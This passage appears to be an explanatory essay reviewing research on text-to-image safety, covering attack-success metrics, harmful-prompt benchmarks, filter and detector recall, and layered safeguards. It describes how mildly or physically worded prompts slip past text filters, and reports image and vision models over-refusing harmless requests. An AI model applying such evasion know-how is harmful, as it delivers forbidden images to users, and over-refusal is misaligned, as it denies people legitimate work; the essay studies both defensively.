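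The number of attempts matters too, and there are two common ways to count them. *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers* (2026) defines both for a test with N prompts and K pictures per prompt. Let bᵢₖ be 1 if the judge flags picture k from prompt i, and 0 if not. Then

share of pictures flagged = (1 / NK) Σᵢ Σₖ bᵢₖ

share of prompts with any flagged picture = (1 / N) Σᵢ maxₖ bᵢₖ

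The second formula counts a prompt as a success if even one of its pictures is flagged, so more attempts can only raise the rate. If every picture independently has a chance p of being harmful, the chance that at least one of K pictures is harmful is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ:

| Chance per picture | 1 picture | 2 pictures | 10 pictures | 12 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 10% | 11% |
| 5% | 5% | 10% | 40% | 46% |
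| 10% | 10% | 19% | 65% | 72% |
| 20% | 20% | 36% | 89% | 93% |

A generator that produces a harmful picture one time in ten would therefore have a success rate of 10% if the tester makes one picture per prompt, or 65% if the tester makes ten. The 10% figure is the chance that a single request succeeds, while 65% is closer to what a persistent user could achieve if nothing stopped the repeated attempts.

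In practice, some prompts are much more likely than others to produce a harmful picture. Suppose 100 prompts produce ten pictures each, and 100 of the 1,000 pictures, or 10%, are harmful. If every prompt produced one harmful picture, the share of prompts that produced at least one is 100%. If ten prompts produced only harmful pictures and the other 90 produced none, that share is 10%. A reader needs both the share of pictures and the share of prompts to tell whether a generator fails occasionally on many prompts or reliably on a few.

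Schramowski and colleagues used a third measure, which is even easier to misread because it describes only the worst batch of pictures. They estimated that someone who generated ten pictures from each of 25 prompts in their dataset could expect 96% of the pictures from the worst prompt to be inappropriate. The average across all pictures was 39%. Their strongest safeguard lowered that average to 9%, but the figure for the worst prompt was still 60%.

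A judge's mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts. Schramowski and colleagues estimated that their classifiers wrongly flagged about 9% of acceptable pictures. If the classifiers also caught every bad picture, the true share of inappropriate pictures would have been about 33% rather than 39%. If a generator never produced a harmful picture, a judge with the same error rate that checked ten pictures per prompt would still flag at least one picture for 61% of the prompts, assuming its mistakes were independent. Real mistakes tend to cluster on certain kinds of picture, so the inflation would usually be smaller, but under the second formula every extra picture is another chance for the judge to record a false success.

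The judge also has to check whether the picture shows the harmful content the prompt was meant to produce. The I2P classifiers only assessed whether a picture was inappropriate, so they would count a nude figure as a success even if the prompt had asked for a battlefield.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report much higher rates of harmful pictures for *T2I-RiskyPrompt* than for the older datasets. They started with 12,251 prompts and had a chat model rewrite them to express each forbidden subject clearly. They then removed near-duplicates, made four pictures from each remaining prompt with two image generators, and discarded prompts whose pictures lacked the intended content. This left 6,432 prompts covering sexual and violent content, disturbing images, illegal activity, copyright and politics.

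In the main test, eight open image generators each made two pictures per prompt, and a prompt counted as a success if the judge flagged either one. The average success rate ranged from 77% to 92% across generators. Stable Diffusion 3 had the highest rate, partly because it was one of the two generators the researchers had used to select the prompts.

The researchers used a VLM as the judge and told it which forbidden elements to look for in each picture. On pictures known to contain those elements, it gave the right answer 91.8% of the time. This method checks for the requested scene better than a general classifier does, although a picture could contain the listed elements and still get the rest of the scene wrong.

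In a second comparison, Zhang and colleagues ran prompts from six datasets through the same eight generators, made one picture per prompt, and checked the pictures with the same two classifiers. On average, the classifiers flagged 74% of the pictures from the new prompts and 32% of those from I2P. Because the setup was the same, the difference must come mostly from the choice and wording of the prompts. The I2P figure also varied by generator, from 22% to 57%.

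The researchers deliberately made the wording of these prompts clear, so the high rates are not evidence about harmless-sounding prompts. A keyword list matched 92.9% of the prompts. Drawing the list from those same prompts inflates that figure, and another test in the paper suggests it is somewhat too high, since 11.9% of prompts still produced a risky picture with the keyword filter in place. Still, it is clear that most of the prompts named or strongly suggested the requested content, so the benchmark mainly measures what open generators do with plain requests.

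*InGuard* (2026), from a team at Alibaba, introduces a benchmark called RevGen and also retests older ones. To write its 10,000 prompts, the team had a VLM describe real pictures, and then had a language model add cartoon characters to some of the descriptions. Five recent open generators made one picture per prompt, and another VLM judged the results. These are the shares of pictures it flagged on the sexual prompts:

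| Source of the prompts | Lowest of five generators | Highest of five generators |
|---|---|---|
| I2P | 3.2% | 16.5% |
| Six-CD | 11.2% | 55.3% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 44.8% | 60.3% |
| RevGen | 30.5% | 76.9% |

Much of the variation across these datasets comes from how researchers built them. Six-CD includes a prompt only if at least four of five pictures made from it were unsafe, and a program optimised Ring-A-Bell's prompts against early versions of Stable Diffusion. *InGuard* notes that both methods raise the rate by design. I2P has no such filter, and its figures are far lower.

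In 2022, the classifiers flagged 35% of the pictures from I2P's sexual prompts, compared with 3.2% to 16.5% in this test. The two tests used different judges, and the 2022 classifiers were known to be overcautious, so the lower rates don't necessarily mean that newer generators are safer. The newer generators may also follow prompts more closely and add less unrequested nudity. The two tests don't show how much of the drop comes from the judges and how much from the generators.

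RevGen also contains groups of acceptable prompts, some deliberately close to a forbidden subject. The judge flagged no more than 3.2% of the pictures in any of these groups. One group describes characters that share visual features with protected cartoon characters but are meant to be different. The full descriptions that He and colleagues wrote to reproduce a protected character succeeded far more often, so a few shared features are evidently much less likely to reproduce the original.

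Neither benchmark reports separate success rates for explicit and implicit wording. RevGen grades prompts by the severity of what they ask for, so a mild request gets the same grade whether its wording is plain or veiled. *Adversarial Nibbler* comes closer, because its raters judged the prompts and pictures separately. They judged the pictures unsafe for 60% of the prompts they considered safe and 82% of those they considered unsafe. But participants submitted only pictures they thought were unsafe, so the 60% is how often raters agreed with them, not how often a safe prompt leads to an unsafe picture.

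### The rates that are still missing

The competition used public services with some filtering, but those services are three years old. The newer tests use open generators and mostly measure what the models draw without external safeguards. *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), for example, tested seven models on 1,184 prompts from four earlier studies with all of them switched off. This is a sensible way to compare models, but users of a commercial product also have to get past its filters. Companies can test the whole product, as OpenAI did in 2026, though outsiders can't easily check the results.

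None of these datasets gives a rate for prompts that describe a scene only through texture, motion and colour. The visual synonyms in *Adversarial Nibbler* are the nearest match, but a prompt with a visual synonym may be mostly in plain words. The competition did not record which strategy people used in their unsuccessful attempts, so 87 submitted pairs with a visual synonym could have come from 100 attempts or several thousand.

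The test suggested earlier for emotional force, which compares pictures from plain and reworded prompts, could also measure how often reworded prompts lead to harmful pictures. Researchers would need to choose the scenes before seeing any pictures, make the same number of pictures from each wording and count every failed attempt.

Neither I2P nor RevGen shows how often someone who wants an innocent picture gets a harmful one. The I2P prompts came from real users, but researchers found them by searching for harmful subjects. Many of RevGen's acceptable prompts are close to being unacceptable, and the judge may have flagged some pictures by mistake.

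That matters because harmful pictures produced by accident could outnumber those produced on purpose, even if each innocent request is very unlikely to go wrong. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, and 1,000 of them use harmless wording to try to get a forbidden picture. If 30% of those succeed, the service produces 300 harmful pictures. If only 0.1% of the other 999,000 requests go wrong by accident, it produces another 999. A benchmark might estimate the 30%, but the service would have to sample its own traffic to find the other numbers. People would need to check pictures that its filters had passed as well as those they had blocked.

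## Which safeguards work when the wording is clean?

Clean wording helps a user get past a safeguard only to the extent that the safeguard relies on the words. Simple text filters check only the words and do badly. Checks on the image, either finished or partly generated, do much better, and a product that checks both prompt and image does better still, though some violating images get past every layer. None of the published tests described here used requests that gave only texture, motion and colour. The closest evidence comes from mild-sounding prompts from real users and from sets of harmless pictures that together imply something harmful.

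### Seven detectors on the same prompts

A detector can catch more unsafe prompts if it also blocks more harmless ones, so a fair comparison holds the false alarm rate constant. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared seven detectors this way in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*. They set each detector's threshold so that it blocked at most 15 of 300 harmless prompts, a false positive rate of at most 5%, and measured its recall, the share of unsafe prompts it caught. They used five open image generators and eight sets of prompts about nudity or violence.

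The table averages some of their results over the five generators. I2P, the collection of prompts that people typed into Stable Diffusion, comes closest to clean wording. The Ring-A-Bell prompts are very different because a program produced them by searching for text whose embedding carries the forbidden concept.

| Detector | What it inspects | Nudity, I2P | Violence, I2P | Violence, Ring-A-Bell |
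|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | The words | 10.9% | 20.5% | 35.1% |
| Latent Guard | The prompt's embedding | 22.0% | 20.2% | 54.8% |
| GuardT2I | The embedding, turned back into words | 50.7% | 17.4% | 25.2% |
| DAG | Links between the unfinished picture and forbidden subjects | 83.7% | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Wukong | The generator's internal features | 86.3% | 76.5% | 81.9% |
| IGD | The noise the generator plans to remove | 91.6% | 76.3% | 91.1% |
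| CSTI | The prompt's effect inside the generator | 97.8% | 85.9% | 99.1% |

On the violent I2P prompts, the three detectors that had only the prompt caught about a fifth, while Wukong, IGD and CSTI, which had access to the unfinished picture, caught three quarters or more. DAG had access to the picture too but caught only 29%, so this access does not guarantee a high detection rate.

Li and colleagues built CSTI and had to adapt some of the other detectors to newer generators, so CSTI's lead over Wukong and IGD may not hold in other tests. The gap between those three and the prompt-only detectors is too large to dismiss for these reasons. But the test counted prompts rather than images, because the team wanted to stop risky requests whether or not they would have succeeded. Many I2P prompts produce harmless images, so CSTI's 86% recall doesn't mean it would have prevented 86% of the violating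 images.

### What the words and the embedding reveal

A text classifier learns from labelled examples which wording tends to be unacceptable. It takes little compute and stops plainly worded requests before the system generates an image. The classifier in this test dates from 2022, and newer ones may do better. But any classifier that blocks "white cylinder" will also block harmless requests, such as one for a lampshade.

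Latent Guard checks for forbidden concepts in a representation learned for that purpose, which it computes from a text encoder's embedding of the prompt. In principle, it could catch a request for a cake that never mentions one, if the description's representation is close enough to the concept's. The CLIP experiments described earlier give a reason for doubt, since short descriptions without names matched their objects poorly. Latent Guard beat the text classifier on the Ring-A-Bell violence prompts, by 55% to 35%, but the two were level on the violent I2P prompts.

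Unsafe terms also seem to be scattered across the embeddings rather than gathered in one region. In *Keep It CALM*, Park, Lee and Shim (2026) took 30 unsafe terms from each of seven categories, such as violence, hate and self-harm, and calculated their effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions over which their embeddings spread. It was about 22 for a single category and 187, out of a possible 210, for all seven together. The categories had no more in common with one another than unrelated harmless categories did. When the researchers built an unsafe region from six categories, it covered the seventh much less well than the original six, and adding directions did not close the gap.

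Widening the region also distorts nearby harmless ideas, such as medical emergencies and combat sports. Park and colleagues studied safeguards that remove the unsafe part of a prompt's embedding rather than block the prompt, but blocking with a fixed region involves much the same trade-off. If a region that includes violence can miss self-harm when both are in plain words, it seems unlikely to cover every physical description of either.

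Their own method, CALM, compares the prompt with pairs of terms, one unsafe and one harmless. If x is the prompt's embedding, u the unsafe term's and b the harmless term's, the margin is

m = cos(x, u) − cos(x, b)

Suppose the cylinder request has a similarity of 0.31 to "birthday cake" and 0.27 to "loaf of bread". Because the margin of 0.04 is positive, CALM shifts the prompt towards its harmless counterpart. The prompt only has to be closer to "birthday cake" than to "loaf of bread", even if it isn't very close to either. This could help with clean wording, but the result depends on the pair chosen. If the harmless term were "table lamp", the margin for the same request might well be negative.

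GuardT2I uses a language model to turn the prompt's embedding back into ordinary language, so that a filter can judge the result. This is a sensible defence against prompts that look like gibberish to a person but still guide the generator, and it caught about 84% of the Ring-A-Bell nudity prompts. But a physical rewording is already in ordinary language. Translating the cylinder request back into words may give another sentence about a cylinder, unless the language model also infers what the cylinder is. GuardT2I's 17% recall on violent I2P prompts fits this explanation, though Li and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

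### Checking the picture before it is finished

A diffusion model builds a picture over many steps, so a detector can inspect it partway through and stop the process. By then the picture's content is partly determined, but the remaining noise makes that content harder to recognise.

FlowGuard, from Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *FLOWGUARD*, deals with the noise by making a rough sketch. Most diffusion models work on a compressed version of the picture and convert it into a normal one only at the end, which takes a lot of computing. FlowGuard replaces that conversion with a simple formula:

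sketch = Wz + b

Here z is the compressed picture, and W and b are numbers fitted separately for each generator. As few as 100 example pairs were enough to produce a recognisable sketch of 128 by 128 pixels. FlowGuard then blurs the sketch to suppress the noise and passes it to an image classifier. The researchers trained the classifier on clear pictures first, then on noisier ones in stages.

After 20 of 50 generation steps, FlowGuard caught 88% to 94% of the unsafe pictures from the five generators used in its training, and 65% to 87% of those from four others. Yang and colleagues labelled each attempt by its finished picture, so these figures measure how well FlowGuard detects harmful pictures, not suspicious prompts. An ordinary image classifier that had never trained on half-formed pictures flagged every one of them. LlavaGuard, a VLM built for safety checks, flagged none of the unsafe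 half-formed pictures from two of the generators. Operators therefore can't just move an existing output check to an earlier step.

FlowGuard has a weak point because it checks a coarse, blurred sketch of the image. The sketch may be enough to show nudity, but telling juice from blood may depend on details that have not formed yet or that the blurring removes. Mastria and colleagues found that even people could seldom identify attacks and injuries in the most heavily blurred photographs.

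CSTI skips the sketch. It compares the numbers that one internal layer computes for the two estimates described earlier, one made with the prompt and one without:

D = H(with prompt) − H(without prompt)

For each feature in that layer, CSTI records the average difference across the picture and the root mean square, which measures the size of the difference regardless of direction. If the prompt raises a feature by 2 in half of the picture and lowers it by 2 in the other half, the average is 0 but the root mean square is 2. It takes these readings at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50, and a simple classifier turns them into a score. Recall was 94.5% with both measures, 86% with the averages alone and 83% with the root mean squares alone.

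To set the threshold, CSTI compares each request's score, s, with the scores of n harmless examples:

p = (1 + number of harmless examples scoring at least s) / (n + 1)

The standard setting uses 200 harmless examples and stops the request if p is 0.075 or less, which means that at most 14 of the examples scored at least as high as the request. This limits false alarms to an average of 7.5% of harmless requests, but only if those requests resemble the 200 examples. A service used mainly by crime novelists might have a very different rate.

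CSTI may do well on mild prompts because it measures what the prompt does to the generator. If the generator has learned that a white cylinder with a ring of lights is usually a cake, its internal features may shift much as they would for "cake". The method could therefore suit reworded prompts, but this is my interpretation, and nobody has yet compared the two kinds of prompt directly.

The method also requires access to the generator's internals, and it needs a separate detector for each generator and each forbidden subject. Li and colleagues built detectors for only two subjects, nudity and violence.

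### Checking the finished picture

An output check has the best evidence, because it judges the picture the user would receive, but its accuracy varies widely with the subject. Giakoumoglou, Schinas and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, tested three checkers on 1,500 pictures from five open generators, each rated by at least four people. In the table, the first figure is recall and the second is precision, the share of flagged pictures that people also considered harmful.

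| Content | OpenAI's moderation service | Amazon Rekognition | ShieldGemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence or gore | 68.6% / 93.4% | 63.4% / 93.7% | 37.2% / 59.3% |
| Sexual content | 30.4% / 98.2% | 70.7% / 64.7% | 20.1% / 10.0% |
| Self-harm | 14.9% / 93.3% | 64.9% / 17.5% | 58.5% / 9.4% |
| Hate speech | 4.3% / 3.5% | 6.8% / 100% | 56.0% / 22.4% |
| Harmful stereotypes | 8.2% / 5.2% | 0% / 0% | 31.7% / 9.9% |

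Some of these failures occur because the threshold is too high, not because the checker can't tell harmful pictures from harmless ones. The researchers measured how often a randomly chosen harmful picture would score higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, where guessing gives 50%. OpenAI's service scored 95% for self-harm but caught only 15% of those pictures at the standard threshold. An operator could catch many more by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms. For stereotypes, the same service scored 47%, so no threshold would help. Neither it nor ShieldGemma has a category for stereotypes or hate speech, so the researchers had to use the highest score from the existing categories.

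The recall figures somewhat understate how well the safeguards work, because Giakoumoglou and colleagues counted even mildly harmful pictures as harmful. But their prompts were deliberately explicit, and a reworded prompt may well produce a less blatant picture, which would be harder to catch.

### When the harm lies in the combination

Each part of a reworded scene may be harmless on its own. In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) studied a version of this problem using sets of pictures. Each picture is acceptable by itself, but together they imply something harmful, such as violence or an illegal sale. The test had 287 harmful sets and 287 harmless ones.

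The moderation services accept only one picture at a time, so the researchers joined each set into a single image for them. They gave the general-purpose models each set both as separate pictures and as a single image. The first figure in each cell is the share of harmful sets caught, and the second is the share of harmless sets passed.

| Checker | Pictures joined | Pictures separate |
|---|---|---|
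| Alibaba's moderation service | 10.5% / 95.1% | not tested |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 16.4% / 96.5% | not tested |
| Baidu's moderation service | 22.0% / 96.5% | not tested |
| Tencent's moderation service | 30.0% / 83.3% | not tested |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.5% / 89.9% | 75.6% / 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.1% / 90.9% | 94.1% / 67.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.4% / 90.2% | 86.1% / 81.2% |

On joined pictures, which allow a direct comparison, the three general-purpose models caught 59% to 71% of the harmful sets, while the services caught 10% to 30%. The models had an advantage because they also helped label the data. When all three agreed on a set, their verdict automatically became its label, and people checked the sets on which they disagreed. This probably explains some of the gap, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

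Claude Opus 4.6 caught far more harmful sets when it received the pictures separately, but it also wrongly flagged about a third of the harmless sets. GPT-5.4 missed one harmful set because it treated the pictures as unrelated outdoor scenes, and it mistook a set showing tickets, cash and handwritten records for an illegal deal when the set fitted an ordinary exchange between collectors. To find an implied harm, a model has to connect details that may be unrelated, and this also leads to false accusations.

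Training on this kind of problem helps. Lv and colleagues built a checker called MiShield from Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model that had caught 45% of the harmful sets. They trained it on 2,294 examples with short explanations that list the important objects and how they relate, then end with a verdict. MiShield caught 92% of the harmful sets and passed 90% of the harmless ones. Its test examples came from the same collection as its training examples, which inflates these scores. On an outside collection of single pictures, its accuracy was 77.9%, only slightly above GPT-5.4's 76.3%.

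### Two layers in one product

Testing checkers separately doesn't show how much protection a product gets from using several together. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives figures for one such combination. Classifiers first judge the request. A safety model that OpenAI trained to reason about its content policies then checks the text and images that go into the generator and the picture that comes out.

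OpenAI also calculated what each layer would have caught in the test described earlier, which used prompts designed to elicit violating images. It did this for instant mode and for thinking mode, in which the system reasons and can use tools before drawing. Violating images were so rare in thinking mode that the company ran the prompts again to collect more.

| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
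| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the prompt layer | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the image layer | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by at least one layer | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

Two layers help most when they make different mistakes. If their misses were independent, the share of violating images that passed both would be

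P(both miss) = P(prompt layer misses) × P(image layer misses)

If the two layers missed violating images independently, the share passing both would be the product of their miss rates. For instant mode, this is (156/685) × (87/685), or 2.9%, which is about 20 images. The actual number was 27 (3.9%), a difference on the edge of what chance could explain. For thinking mode, the product is (242/464) × (107/464), or 12.0%, which is about 56 images. The actual number was 58 (12.5%), which is no real difference.

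The same counts are the closest the card comes to a result for clean wording. In instant mode, 156 violating images came from requests that the prompt layer would have passed, and the image layer caught 129 of them, or 83%. In thinking mode, it caught 184 of 242, or 76%. A request that gets past the prompt layer is therefore only slightly more likely than others to get past the image layer. If a rewording always got past the prompt layer and produced images like these, 17% to 24% of its violating images would reach the user, compared with 4% to 12.5% for the whole test.

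That estimate is rough, because OpenAI doesn't report reworded prompts separately. Some of those 156 requests may have passed because they were borderline, or because the picture turned out more harmful than the prompt suggested. OpenAI is also reporting on its own product, and it used a model to grade the results. If the grader misses some of the same violating pictures as the image layer, those pictures aren't counted as violations, and the true recall is lower than the table suggests.

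OpenAI also reports that over 99% of the attempts in each mode had a safe outcome. Most of that comes from the generator rather than the filters, since 78% of the pictures in instant mode were acceptable before filtering. The figure is also per attempt. If 0.9% of attempts deliver a violating image and each attempt is independent, someone who makes 50 attempts has about a 35% chance of getting at least one. Watching for repeated attempts by the same user is therefore a separate safeguard that doesn't depend on catching any particular picture. OpenAI says that it monitors use both live and afterwards.

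The security company Mindgard got violent and sexualised pictures from ChatGPT with a prompt that appeared harmless, according to B2B News' *ChatGPT safeguards questioned after violent image test* (2026).

OpenAI says the safeguards for ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, rest on the same foundations, so the earlier figures are probably still a rough guide. The company launched Images 2.6 that November. *OpenAI Images 2.6 Brings GIF Creation and 50% Faster Generation* (CIOL, 2026) reports OpenAI's figure of about 4 billion pictures a week across its products. If one in a million were a violating image that had passed every check, there would be 4,000 such images a week.

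### Changing the request instead of blocking it

OpenAI attributes the lower share of violating images in thinking mode to safe completion, its name for training the model to turn a harmful request into an acceptable one. For example, someone who asked for a forbidden cake might receive a picture of a party table with no cake.

The card doesn't include an explanation for the simultaneous fall in recall. Recall most likely fell because safe completion removed the easy cases. The model changes any request it detects as harmful, and the filters would probably have detected the same requests. The remaining violating images are fewer and harder for both the model and the filters to detect.

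The numbers fit this explanation. For every 10,000 pictures, instant mode produced about 2,200 violating images, of which 87 would have passed both layers. Thinking mode produced about 670, of which 84 would have passed. Safe completion removed some 1,500 violating images, nearly all of which the filters would have stopped anyway. With so few misses in either mode, a modest difference could have gone undetected, but the test gives little evidence that thinking mode lets fewer violating images reach users. The clearer benefit is that many users get an acceptable picture instead of a block.

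Safe completion also relies on the model recognising what a reworded request describes. If the model doesn't, its extra reasoning could make matters worse by filling in details the user left out.

A safeguard can also generate the picture before deciding whether to change the request. Jeon, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Prompt Refinement for Safer Text-to-Image Generation*, trained a small VLM to inspect both the prompt and the picture, then either keep the picture or rewrite the prompt and try again. This suits clean wording because the VLM can recognise the cake in the picture without having to predict what the generator will do with a white cylinder and some lights.

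An early version of the system made modest gains. On I2P prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4, two image classifiers flagged 38% of the pictures when an earlier method rewrote the prompts without looking at any pictures. With the VLM, the figure was 35% after one round and 31% after three. For violence, it fell from 27% to 25% in the first round and then stopped falling. The test had only 50 prompts per category, so that two-point difference means very little.

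### When the picture itself is ambiguous

Suppose a generated picture shows a dark red liquid on a white floor. In a photograph, the liquid would actually have been blood, juice or paint. Here there was never any liquid, so an output check can only estimate what viewers will think the picture shows. For most purposes that is the right thing to estimate, since viewers react to what they think they are seeing.

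Harmful images can be hard for both checkers and people to judge. Lv and colleagues found that MiShield was weaker on gore and sexual content than on weapons, drugs or fighting, and that red liquids, props and mannequins could pass for food, art or medical material. In the study by Giakoumoglou and colleagues, people agreed closely about violence, sexual content and self-harm, but less about hate speech and stereotypes, where the meaning depends more on context. They disagreed, for example, about a generated picture of a rally with British flags.

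The check can sometimes use the rest of the picture to distinguish blood from juice. A broken glass and a breakfast table suggest juice. It can also use the conversation, if the user has said what the picture is for. The prompt is less trustworthy, because a user who wants blood has a reason to write "red liquid". An unusual description can even suggest blood, since people who want a picture of juice normally ask for juice. However, artists and people writing in a second language also describe things in roundabout ways.

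If doubt remains, the operator has to decide how much doubt is acceptable. Let p be the probability that viewers would see something forbidden, M the cost of letting a violating image through and B the cost of blocking an acceptable one. Blocking makes sense when pM is greater than (1 − p)B, which is the same as

p > B / (B + M)

If missing a forbidden image is nine times as bad as blocking an allowed one, the check should block any image with more than a 10% chance of being forbidden. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should block only above 50%. The same picture of a red puddle could therefore reasonably pass in one product and be blocked in another, and improving the classifier wouldn't change that.

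A system that generates pictures can also redraw an ambiguous one, which a service that moderates other people's photographs can't do. If a picture could show either spilt juice or blood, the system can add broken glass and an orange or two to make it clearly juice. This stops people from getting a picture of blood, with little loss to those who wanted juice.

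## What does stricter screening cost people with legitimate requests?

Stricter screening mostly hurts people whose harmless requests resemble harmful ones. In a 2025 test, image generators turned down between 2% and 52% of harmless prompts that sounded alarming, and the systems that stopped more harmful prompts tended to turn down more harmless ones too. That test left out prompts that use innocent wording to get a harmful picture, so it doesn't measure how many harmless requests would be blocked by screening for them. The number could easily be high, because if forbidden requests are rare, most of the requests that even an accurate safeguard blocks will be acceptable.

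### People who describe surfaces for a living

Physical description is hard to screen because many people use it for legitimate requests. A painter may ask for a thin red glaze running down a rough white ground. A film crew planning a kitchen scene may need to see how spilt syrup catches the light from a window. A medical illustrator describes tissue by its colour, sheen and grain, and a scientist who studies fluids may want to see a drop of dye hitting a shallow layer of milk. Naming a subject wouldn't make these requests clearer, because each is about a surface or a movement.

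Banning words can also make honest users write like evasive ones. In 2023 Midjourney blocked prompts containing words such as "placenta" and "cervix", though it allowed "liver" and "kidney", according to MIT Technology Review's *AI image generator Midjourney blocks porn by banning words about the human* (2023). Some people who tried the banned words temporarily lost access. Midjourney's founder, David Holz, called the ban a stopgap while the company improved its AI. An illustrator working on a textbook about childbirth would have had to describe the placenta by its shape, colour and texture. The more often people have to reword innocent requests this way, the harder it is to infer intent from wording.

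### Harmless prompts that sound alarming

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the first large test of over-refusal in image generators. It has 4,600 harmless prompts across nine subjects, including violence, self-harm, sexual content and privacy. For seven of the subjects, the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash turned harmless questions from a test set for chat models into image requests. The existing questions about violence and discrimination were too mild to trigger a safeguard, so Gemini wrote new prompts for those subjects.

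Gemini then removed any prompts that had turned out harmful. People checked a sample and agreed with more than 92% of Gemini's "harmless" verdicts in every subject. Next, Chameleon-7B, an open model, responded to each prompt eight times, and the researchers kept the prompts it refused often enough. They also had Gemini write harmful versions of 1,800 of the prompts, and 1,785 of those versions remained after checks.

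The team tested four image generators, including DALL·E 3 both in ChatGPT and through the developer API. They counted a prompt as rejected if the system returned no picture or a blacked-out one, so the figures combine the models' own refusals with blocks by filters. They counted a harmful prompt as handled safely if the system rejected it or at least two of three VLMs judged the picture harmless.

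| System | Harmless prompts turned down | Harmless violence prompts turned down | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 2.0% | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| DALL·E 3, API | 18.5% | 15.0% | 67.4% |
| Imagen 3 | 29.1% | 32.5% | 57.5% |
| FLUX1.1-Pro | 35.9% | 86.5% | 62.2% |
| DALL·E 3, ChatGPT | 51.7% | 34.0% | 82.5% |

Cheng and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 0.898 between safety and over-refusal. This statistic compares rankings, so a value of 1 would mean that a safer system always refused more legitimate requests. The five averages in the table give only 0.7, so the higher figure presumably comes from the breakdown by subject.

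The main exception is the API version of DALL·E 3, which turned down fewer harmless prompts than Imagen 3 or FLUX and still handled more of the harmful ones safely. The researchers credit its text filter, which uses a language model. A filter that judges prompts better can therefore improve both safety and usefulness. The researchers suspect that the ChatGPT version used the same filters with a stricter policy. It handled 15 percentage points more of the harmful prompts safely than the API version, but turned down 33 points more of the harmless ones.

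When prompts involved illegal activities, FLUX and the ChatGPT version of DALL·E 3 refused more harmless prompts than harmful ones. For example, a harmless request for a video game scene about planning drug-smuggling routes was refused, while its harmful counterpart, a request for a realistic version, was accepted.

These rates are much higher than ordinary users would encounter, because the researchers chose prompts that were likely to be refused. The VLM judges also rated 5% to 11% of the results from the harmless prompts as harmful, so a few of the blocks may have been justified. Still, in *Fictional Horror Creature Creations*, an undated post on OpenAI's forum, a horror artist reports that ChatGPT blocks descriptions of invented monsters that contain no graphic violence. This is one person's account, and the blocked prompts may have been more graphic than the artist suggests.

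A service could rewrite blocked prompts so that they pass. Cheng and colleagues tested this with Gemini, which either added a safe context, such as education, or replaced the sensitive terms with neutral ones. For illegal activities, rewriting cut DALL·E 3's refusal rate in ChatGPT from 74% to 3%, but human reviewers found that only 44% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning. For sexual content, 66% kept their meaning, and Imagen 3 still refused about half of them. Adding context usually preserved the meaning, while replacing terms often distorted it. A user whose rewritten request passes may therefore get an image of something they didn't ask for.

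Newer generators also differ widely in how often they return no picture. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotypes in generated pictures, found that Google's Nano Banana 2 returned none for 21.2% of requests, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT Image 2. For requests about race, Nano Banana 2's rate was 44%. The prompts it refused on all three attempts included a neutral one about the social and cultural outlook of Persian people.

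*OVERT* deliberately excludes prompts that seem safe but are meant to produce a harmful picture. Its harmless prompts sound worse than they are, so a filter that looks for alarming words will block many of them but allow the painter's glaze request. Requests like the painter's start being refused only when a provider tightens its screening to catch rewording, and *OVERT* doesn't test that.

### Asking a model to describe what it sees

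Users of VLMs, such as blind readers, face a related problem when the request is harmless but the picture isn't. *DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) tested 18 VLMs with the instruction "Describe the image" on 1,200 images of harmful written instructions and on harmless versions of the same images.

Almost every model described the harmless images. GPT-4.1 refused 70.4% of the harmful ones, while the newer GPT-5 refused 2.8%. Ren and colleagues wanted a third kind of answer, called safe completion, in which the model describes the background, lettering and layout and warns about the harmful text without repeating it. The best model, GPT-5-Nano, did this 12.9% of the time.

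The refusal figures can include good answers, because the researchers' two scoring systems overlap. A human who gave the ideal answer every time scored 100% for both safe completion and refusal. GPT-5-Nano's 14.5% refusal rate could therefore consist mostly of good answers. GPT-4.1 produced almost no safe completions, so nearly all its refusals were unhelpful. It is also debatable whether the ideal answer should leave out the text. A website moderator needs to know what a threatening sign says, and reading out a dangerous question does much less damage than answering it.

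These images contained only text, so the results may not apply to violent scenes. But visual noise, which has nothing to do with harm, raised GPT-4.1's refusal rate from 70% to 82% when the researchers put it behind the text.

### A blank image makes some models refuse

An even less informative cue can have a much larger effect. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (*The Uncontrolled Variable*, 2026) sent VLMs the same written requests with and without a blank white image. The image was always identical, so it revealed nothing about any particular request. The team used 100 neutral instructions, 100 harmless requests that sounded borderline and 100 harmful requests designed to resemble the borderline ones. Each cell gives the rate without the image, then with it.

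| Model | Refused, neutral | Refused, harmless but borderline | Answered harmfully, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |

The blank image made Claude Sonnet 4.6 refuse half or slightly more of the borderline requests it would otherwise have answered, while its refusals of neutral requests stayed the same. It also stopped the model's harmful answers. A tester who used only plainly harmless and plainly harmful requests would have seen the improvement in safety but missed the added refusals of borderline requests.

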